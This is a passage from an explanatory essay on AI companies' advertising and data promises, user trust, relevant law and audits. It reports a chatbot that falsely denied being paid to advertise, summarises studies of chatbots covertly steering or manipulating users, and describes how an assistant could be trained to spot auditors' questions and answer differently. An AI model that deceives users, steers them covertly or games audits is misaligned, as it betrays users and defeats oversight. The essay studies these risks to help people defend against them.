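Kaplan may be right that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the world could end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, rivals had sped up, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and Anthropic had more to lose by stopping. The number of people using Claude had little to do with the change. The episode suggests that a company is least likely to keep a promise to give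 up a competitive advantage when the time comes to act on it.

### Meta and Google

Meta changed how it used people's conversations with its AI assistant, but this broke no promise because it had never promised not to. On 1 October 2025, it said that from 16 December it would use these conversations to personalise posts and ads. Someone who discussed hiking with Meta AI, for example, might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for ads. People could opt out only by not using the assistant.

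Meta already used most of what people did on its apps to choose their ads, so the assistant gave it a new kind of data for the same goal. The timing still fits the view that worse terms follow growth, since Meta AI had passed a billion monthly users earlier that year. Because of local laws, Meta initially left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the policy.

Google chose its words more carefully than OpenAI. In December 2025, after a report that Gemini would soon carry ads, a senior advertising executive said there were no current plans for them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said much the same the next month. Neither statement was a promise, so Google could add ads later without breaking its word. Although Gemini had no ads, Google had been selling them alongside the AI-written answers in its search engine since 2024.

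Google could afford to wait before putting ads in Gemini because search advertising was covering its costs. Facebook also waited before it put ads in WhatsApp. Gemini's size hardly explains Google's decision, because it had hundreds of millions of monthly users by then.

### Perplexity's retreat from ads

In November 2024, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began placing sponsored questions beside its answers and said advertisers wouldn't write or edit the replies. By February 2026, it was phasing ads out. *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026) reports that the company cited users' trust. Perplexity's executives worried that people who saw ads would begin to doubt everything else on the page.

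Perplexity gave up ad revenue because it thought the ads threatened its product, which supports the view that reputation restrains companies. But its ads had earned very little, and it had a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. Subscriptions were worth more to it, and they depended on people believing its answers.

OpenAI began its test at almost the same time and also repeatedly talked about trust. Both companies may have judged their own interests correctly. If so, we can infer little from a small company's refusal about what it would do with a billion users.

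### Character.AI's decline and sale

Character.AI, one of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, claimed about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and earned money from subscriptions and, later, advertising. Its two founders left for Google in 2024 in a deal that also gave Google a licence to its technology.

Families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves sued the company. In October 2025, it announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it set a daily time limit on those conversations until the ban took effect the next month. This protected young users but reduced engagement. The company had known for years that teenagers used the app, so lawsuits and pressure from regulators most likely prompted the change.

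Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company's most valuable remaining assets included a record of what millions of people had confided to chatbot friends and partners. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

Under American law, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal data generally can't sell the data in breach of that policy unless a judge approves, after an independent ombudsman has looked at the risks. But most privacy policies reserve the right to transfer data when the business is sold, so this protection often doesn't apply. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had no such clause and had promised never to share its customers' data. When it failed in 2000, it tried to sell the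 data, but ended up destroying it after regulators intervened.

In early December 2026, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction for a little over $32 million. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale still needs a court's approval. If the company still had 20 million monthly users, the price comes to about $1.60 per user, including the software and the brand.

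Losses and lawsuits, rather than growth or a large user base, forced the sale of Character.AI, which had failed as a business. Its users still face the problem that worries critics of successful platforms, because someone they never chose will now decide what to do with their conversations. A new owner that wants its $32 million back may have very different goals. People who trusted the old company could have protected themselves only by deleting their chats in time, and only if the company then erased them from its own systems too.

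### The promises compared

Meta isn't in this table, since it made no promise that its new policy contradicted.

| Promise or statement | Date | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ads are a last resort | 2024 | Abandoned, though the remark left room for ads | Cost of free users, and an audience worth selling to |
| OpenAI: ads don't influence answers | January 2026 | Outsiders can't check, and nothing contradicts it | None needed |
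| OpenAI: conversations stay private from advertisers | January 2026 | Apparently kept, while OpenAI collects more from advertisers | Advertisers' demand for measurement |
| OpenAI: people can always avoid ads | January 2026 | Kept | Subscriptions bring in more than ads |
| OpenAI: trust comes before revenue | January 2026 | Outsiders can't check | None needed |
| OpenAI: no ads for logged-out users in the first phase | Early 2026 | Broken, or out of date when ads appeared | More space to sell |
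| Anthropic: no training on users' data without explicit permission | June 2024 | Narrowed in August 2025 | Rivals already had such data |
| Anthropic: pause if safety falls behind | September 2023 | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Rivals, and little regulation |
| Google: no current plans for ads in Gemini | December 2025 | Not a promise | Search advertising pays the bills |
| Perplexity: advertisers won't write or edit answers | November 2024 | Overtaken when the company phased out ads | Low ad revenue and worries about trust |
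| Character.AI: data of under-18s won't go to the buyer | December 2026 | Too early to tell | Bankruptcy and pressure from the states |

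## When trust in an AI product is warranted

Trust in an AI product is warranted when the evidence about the company's incentives, limits and conduct justifies relying on it. People need more evidence when they rely on the company for something where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Answers, future conduct and data

Someone who asks an assistant which water heater to buy is trusting the answer it gives today. They can ask a rival assistant the same question or check a few prices, and a bad answer costs them some money on one purchase.

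Someone who relies on an assistant throughout the working day is also trusting the company to act well next year. Testing the assistant's answers today can't show for certain whether it will, but users can limit the harm by leaving if they notice the product getting worse.

Leaving does nothing about information the company already has. A person who tells an assistant about a miscarriage is relying on everyone who will ever control that record, including owners they can't foresee. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of a leak, a sale or a policy change that puts the record to a use the person would have refused. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is

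1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

The 3% is only an illustration, but it shows why a risk that seems small enough to accept for a year may be too large for something permanent.

A company may also be unable to delete data when it wants to. In May 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, a requirement that lasted until late September. The order covered free users and most subscribers, but not Enterprise customers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reminds people who are considering connecting an assistant to other services that they don't control who receives their data. Leaving out names and other identifying details protects users more reliably than any privacy policy.

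### Why good service during growth proves little

Good service while a company is growing is only weak evidence that it won't exploit its users later, because companies that end up exploiting their users also have reason to serve them well during growth.

Suppose half of AI companies are steady and the other half will drift. A steady company treats its users well during growth 99% of the time, and a drifting one does so 95% of the time. Before seeing anything, the odds that a given company is steady are 1 to 1. After seeing good service, they are

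1 × (0.99 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.04 to 1,

which is a probability of 51%. Further years of growth don't add much, because a company that is being nice in order to grow will be nice throughout.

A promise helps only if a drifting company would be reluctant to make it. The last two rows of this table combine the good service with a promise:

| What the company does | Steady companies that would do it | Drifting companies that would do it | Chance it is steady |
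|---|---|---|---|
| Treats users well while growing | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Also publishes principles it can withdraw | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| Also makes a commitment that is costly to break and hard to reverse | 40% | 4% | 91% |

The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that only 4% of drifting companies would make the costly commitment. If 20% would, the chance that a company making it was steady would fall from 91% to 68%. A company that doesn't make the commitment may still be steady, since most steady companies in this example don't make it.

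OpenAI's promise that sponsors won't influence ChatGPT's answers belongs in the second row, because keeping it costs the company little until sponsors offer money for influence, and OpenAI could withdraw it. Anthropic's promise not to sell ads belongs there too. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same reasoning to both companies, arguing that Anthropic could attract people with an ad-free product and change course later. The powers of OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are better evidence because they are harder to reverse, though neither body has yet publicly blocked a profitable plan in order to protect users.

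The calculation also assumes that a company is already one kind or the other, but even sincere founders may not know what they will do under pressure. A binding commitment is still useful then, because it restrains the company even if outsiders learn nothing from it about the people who made it.

### What people say about ads and what they do

In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,085 American adults (EMARKETER, *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*, 2026). Of these, 63% said ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 36% thought ads would simplify their shopping (Ipsos, *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*). But in the Forrester poll a few days later, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, while 6% would switch to a paid plan.

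If both results held for the same people, at least 63 + 83 − 100 = 46% of them would trust the product less but keep using it. The samples were different, and Forrester didn't weight its 409 respondents to represent the public, so the 46% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a company can lose a lot of trust without losing many users.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether visible ads reduce trust. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) tested text and image ads in several positions around and inside a chatbot's answers, and found that they didn't lower satisfaction or trust. But in the earlier experiment with 179 people, reported in *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), those who used a chatbot with labelled ads in its answers found it less trustworthy. Only two people clicked on the disclosure to learn more. Many instead asked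 the chatbot to stop, with requests such as "Remove the portion about Nike, please." One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

That denial is a good reason not to rely on an assistant's answers about its own sponsors. A model may not have information about how its maker earns money, and any instructions to promote a product could also include one to deny doing so.

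### What OpenAI's trust figures leave out

OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian version of its page on testing ads, also includes the March finding of no effect on consumer trust. That finding came only 45 days into the test. Listeners in Pandora's experiment took more than a year to react fully to extra ads, so a loss of trust might not have appeared by then.

OpenAI also didn't publish what it asked people, how many people it asked, or whether it compared those who saw ads with similar people who didn't. A survey of a few hundred users might show "no impact" only because it was too small to detect one.

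Even a large, careful survey could miss covert steering. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

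The steered users trusted the chatbot as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. But they rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tracked only trust and usage would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The usage figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

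The chatbot's steering on basic income hardly changed anyone's opinion, moving views about a tenth as much as a single, openly persuasive conversation did. This is reassuring about politics but less so about shopping. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations because people rarely gave it an opportunity, whereas anyone who asks an assistant what to buy gives it an opportunity to steer them.

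### Laws against deception

American law already forbids companies from deceiving their customers. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead.

OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is specific enough to fall under this law. A promise to put trust ahead of revenue probably isn't, because no court could say exactly when the company had broken it. Users should therefore give more weight to promises that someone could prove false.

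The FTC has also dealt with a similar problem in search engines. In 2002, its staff told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. In 2013, the staff complained that the distinctions had become less noticeable, and said that a voice assistant should tell people aloud which of its results were ads. It would be odd not to expect the same disclosure in typed answers.

The main weakness of enforcement is that somebody has to discover the deception first. Penalties can also come late. Facebook paid no fine in a settlement, finalized in 2012, over charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that settlement. State attorneys general can also bring cases, so enforcement depends less on one agency.

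Deception law also lets a company change its policies, provided it doesn't mislead people about the change. OpenAI could announce that sponsors will influence ChatGPT's recommendations, and the announcement would replace its earlier promise. The law is stricter about data a company has already collected. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, for applying a revised privacy policy to customers who had signed up under the old one.

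### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally towards a person who depends on them. Patients, for example, have to tell doctors private things and can't easily judge the advice they get back, so the law stops doctors from using that position against them. Balkin argued in 2016 that people depend on large online companies in a similar way, and that those companies should owe them a similar but narrower duty.

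Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that a company that profits from showing people ads can't be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, and that the proposal might distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' power. Balkin replied that companies have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute could put the duty to users first.

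Balkin's argument about shareholders is the stronger one, because directors have to follow pollution laws even though those reduce profits too. Khan and Pozen's worry about advertising is harder to answer. A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid an assistant from recommending a worse water heater for a fee, but courts could take years to decide whether it also forbade training a model to bring people back every day.

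Britain took a blunter approach to financial advice, which customers also struggle to judge. Since the end of 2012, it has barred companies that sell investments from paying commission to financial advisers who recommend those investments to the public. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but critics say it left people with small savings without an adviser, because they would now have to pay a fee. A ban on advertising in AI assistants could have the same drawback.

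Congress has not adopted Balkin's idea, though Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill along these lines in 2018 and in later sessions.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Senator Ed Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports the bill, the original version would have banned companies from advertising to minors in chatbots, building profiles of them, training models on their data or designing chatbots to manipulate them into longer use. These bans deal directly with incentives, whereas most privacy laws only require companies to tell people what they are doing.

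The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August, after weakening some parts. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed the private right of action, which would have let families sue companies directly. Families would then have to rely on officials to enforce the law. The bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House after the committee's vote. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

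The bill also wouldn't help adults. And because a company can protect children only if it knows which users are children, a strict rule might lead companies to demand identification from everyone, which would give them one more sensitive record to keep.

### European rules and what labels reveal

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much that helps by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

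| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no real difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. They needed to know what the chatbot was meant to do. For an assistant that carries ads, the equivalent disclosure would be a notice such as "We earn a commission if you buy the first of these", which gives more information than the word "Sponsored".

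General warnings seem to help less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people warned that an AI was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and were slightly less inclined to return, but its advice still influenced them about as much. A company that used such warnings would lose some goodwill while giving its users little protection.

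A warning that points out specific tactics during the conversation can do much more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that highlights manipulative passages and explains what hidden aim they might serve. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret objective, those who had the interface moved 78% less towards that objective. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the interface would also turn people against an honest one.

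All these notices depend on someone reporting the chatbot's purpose truthfully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of intent to be legally binding and open to audit, which Article 50 doesn't require. Other European rules come closer to addressing sponsor steering. EU consumer law already bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, though a regulator would have to argue that an assistant's recommendations count as search results. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban would hardly cover someone steered into paying $80 too much for a water heater.

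### Audits that compare answers with and without ads

An outside auditor could check whether sponsors influence an assistant's answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define that influence as

P(product recommended with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended without it),

for the same user and the same question. The company can estimate both probabilities by running its assistant with and without the intervention. Outsiders normally see only one version, so they can't tell how it would have answered otherwise.

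Recommending a sponsor's product is the easiest kind of influence to find. Qiu and Mei distinguish it from three subtler kinds: changing how an assistant describes a whole category, steering people towards an action, and shaping their preferences over time. Without naming a brand of water heater, an assistant could make repairs sound unreliable, send people to a company that sells quotes from installers, or gradually teach them to replace appliances early.

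The comparison can also fail if the bias comes from training. Suppose OpenAI trained its model on records of which conversations ended in a purchase. Switching off the ads wouldn't remove what the model had learned, so both versions would be equally biased and the audit would find no difference. The auditor would need to see the training data and compare the model with one trained without sales data.

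Companies could also cheat on audits. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a company could similarly train an assistant to recognise an auditor's stock questions and answer them differently. Auditors could make this harder by using conversations donated by ordinary users. Velez and colleagues are optimistic about audits because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. But an auditor would still have to ask about the right subject, since the chatbot Velez and colleagues built didn't mention basic income in most of its answers.

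OpenAI hasn't announced an audit of this kind. Agreeing to one would be good evidence about its intentions, because a company that planned to sell influence would be reluctant to be audited.

### Moving data and deleting it

European privacy law has given people a right to data portability since 2018. They can ask a company for the personal data they provided, in a format that another company's software can read, which makes it easier to leave the first company.

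The right to move personal data to another service doesn't generally cover what a company has inferred about someone. An assistant's conclusion that a user is anxious about money may be more valuable to advertisers than the conversations behind it, yet the user may have no right to take that conclusion elsewhere. Moving data also leaves the original with the old company, so people have to ask separately for deletion, which the law allows in many circumstances.

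The United States has no equivalent federal right, although California and several other states give residents the right to get a copy of their personal data and have it deleted. Elsewhere in the country, users depend on the export tools that companies choose to offer.

### Promises that survive a sale

A company's new owner may want very different things from the old one. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official told both companies in writing that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale. When WhatsApp began sharing data with Facebook two years later, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out of Facebook using theirs for ads. In 2017, when Facebook had owned WhatsApp for more than two years, the European Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information during the merger review about whether it could match accounts on the two services.

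A contract could protect users better than a letter. The company could promise that no future owner will use existing conversations for advertising without new consent, and agree to pay each user a fixed sum if one does. With a billion users and a payment of $10 each, breaking the promise would cost $10 billion, or ten years of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at its August 2026 rate. A buyer would have to account for that before bidding.

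Such a promise would need careful drafting. Courts often refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss. Most terms of service also let the company amend them, and many stop users from suing as a group. If the company went bankrupt, users might have to wait for their $10 along with its other creditors. By then, someone like the buyer of Character.AI's platform could already have their conversations.

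Neither OpenAI's advertising principles nor Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude includes a payment like this. Large business customers are in a stronger position because they can negotiate dates for deleting their data and a right to cancel if the AI company changes ownership.

### Signs to watch for

Some warning signs appear before an assistant's answers get noticeably worse:

| Where to look | What would be worrying |
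|---|---|
| Reports to investors and job advertisements | Daily use or time spent becomes the main measure of success |
| Old and new copies of policy pages | "Never" becomes "not during the test", or a promise disappears |
| Settings after an update | A new use of personal data is already switched on |
| The same question on free and paid plans | Only the free plan favours products that advertise |
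| Terms for outside researchers | The company restricts tests that it used to allow |
| What the company does after admitting a mistake | It keeps a harmful change that raised revenue |

The last of these is the strongest evidence of goal drift, since it is close to the definition. A single change in wording is much weaker evidence, because lawyers revise policies for many reasons. Several changes in the same direction within a year would be harder to explain innocently.

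Before signing a contract, a school or hospital can ask the company to rule out advertising, give notice before replacing the model, and allow independent tests. It can also write a few hundred realistic questions, record the assistant's answers when the contract begins, and ask the same questions again every few months. It should keep the questions private so that the company can't prepare for them, and have its own specialists grade the answers without knowing which are new.
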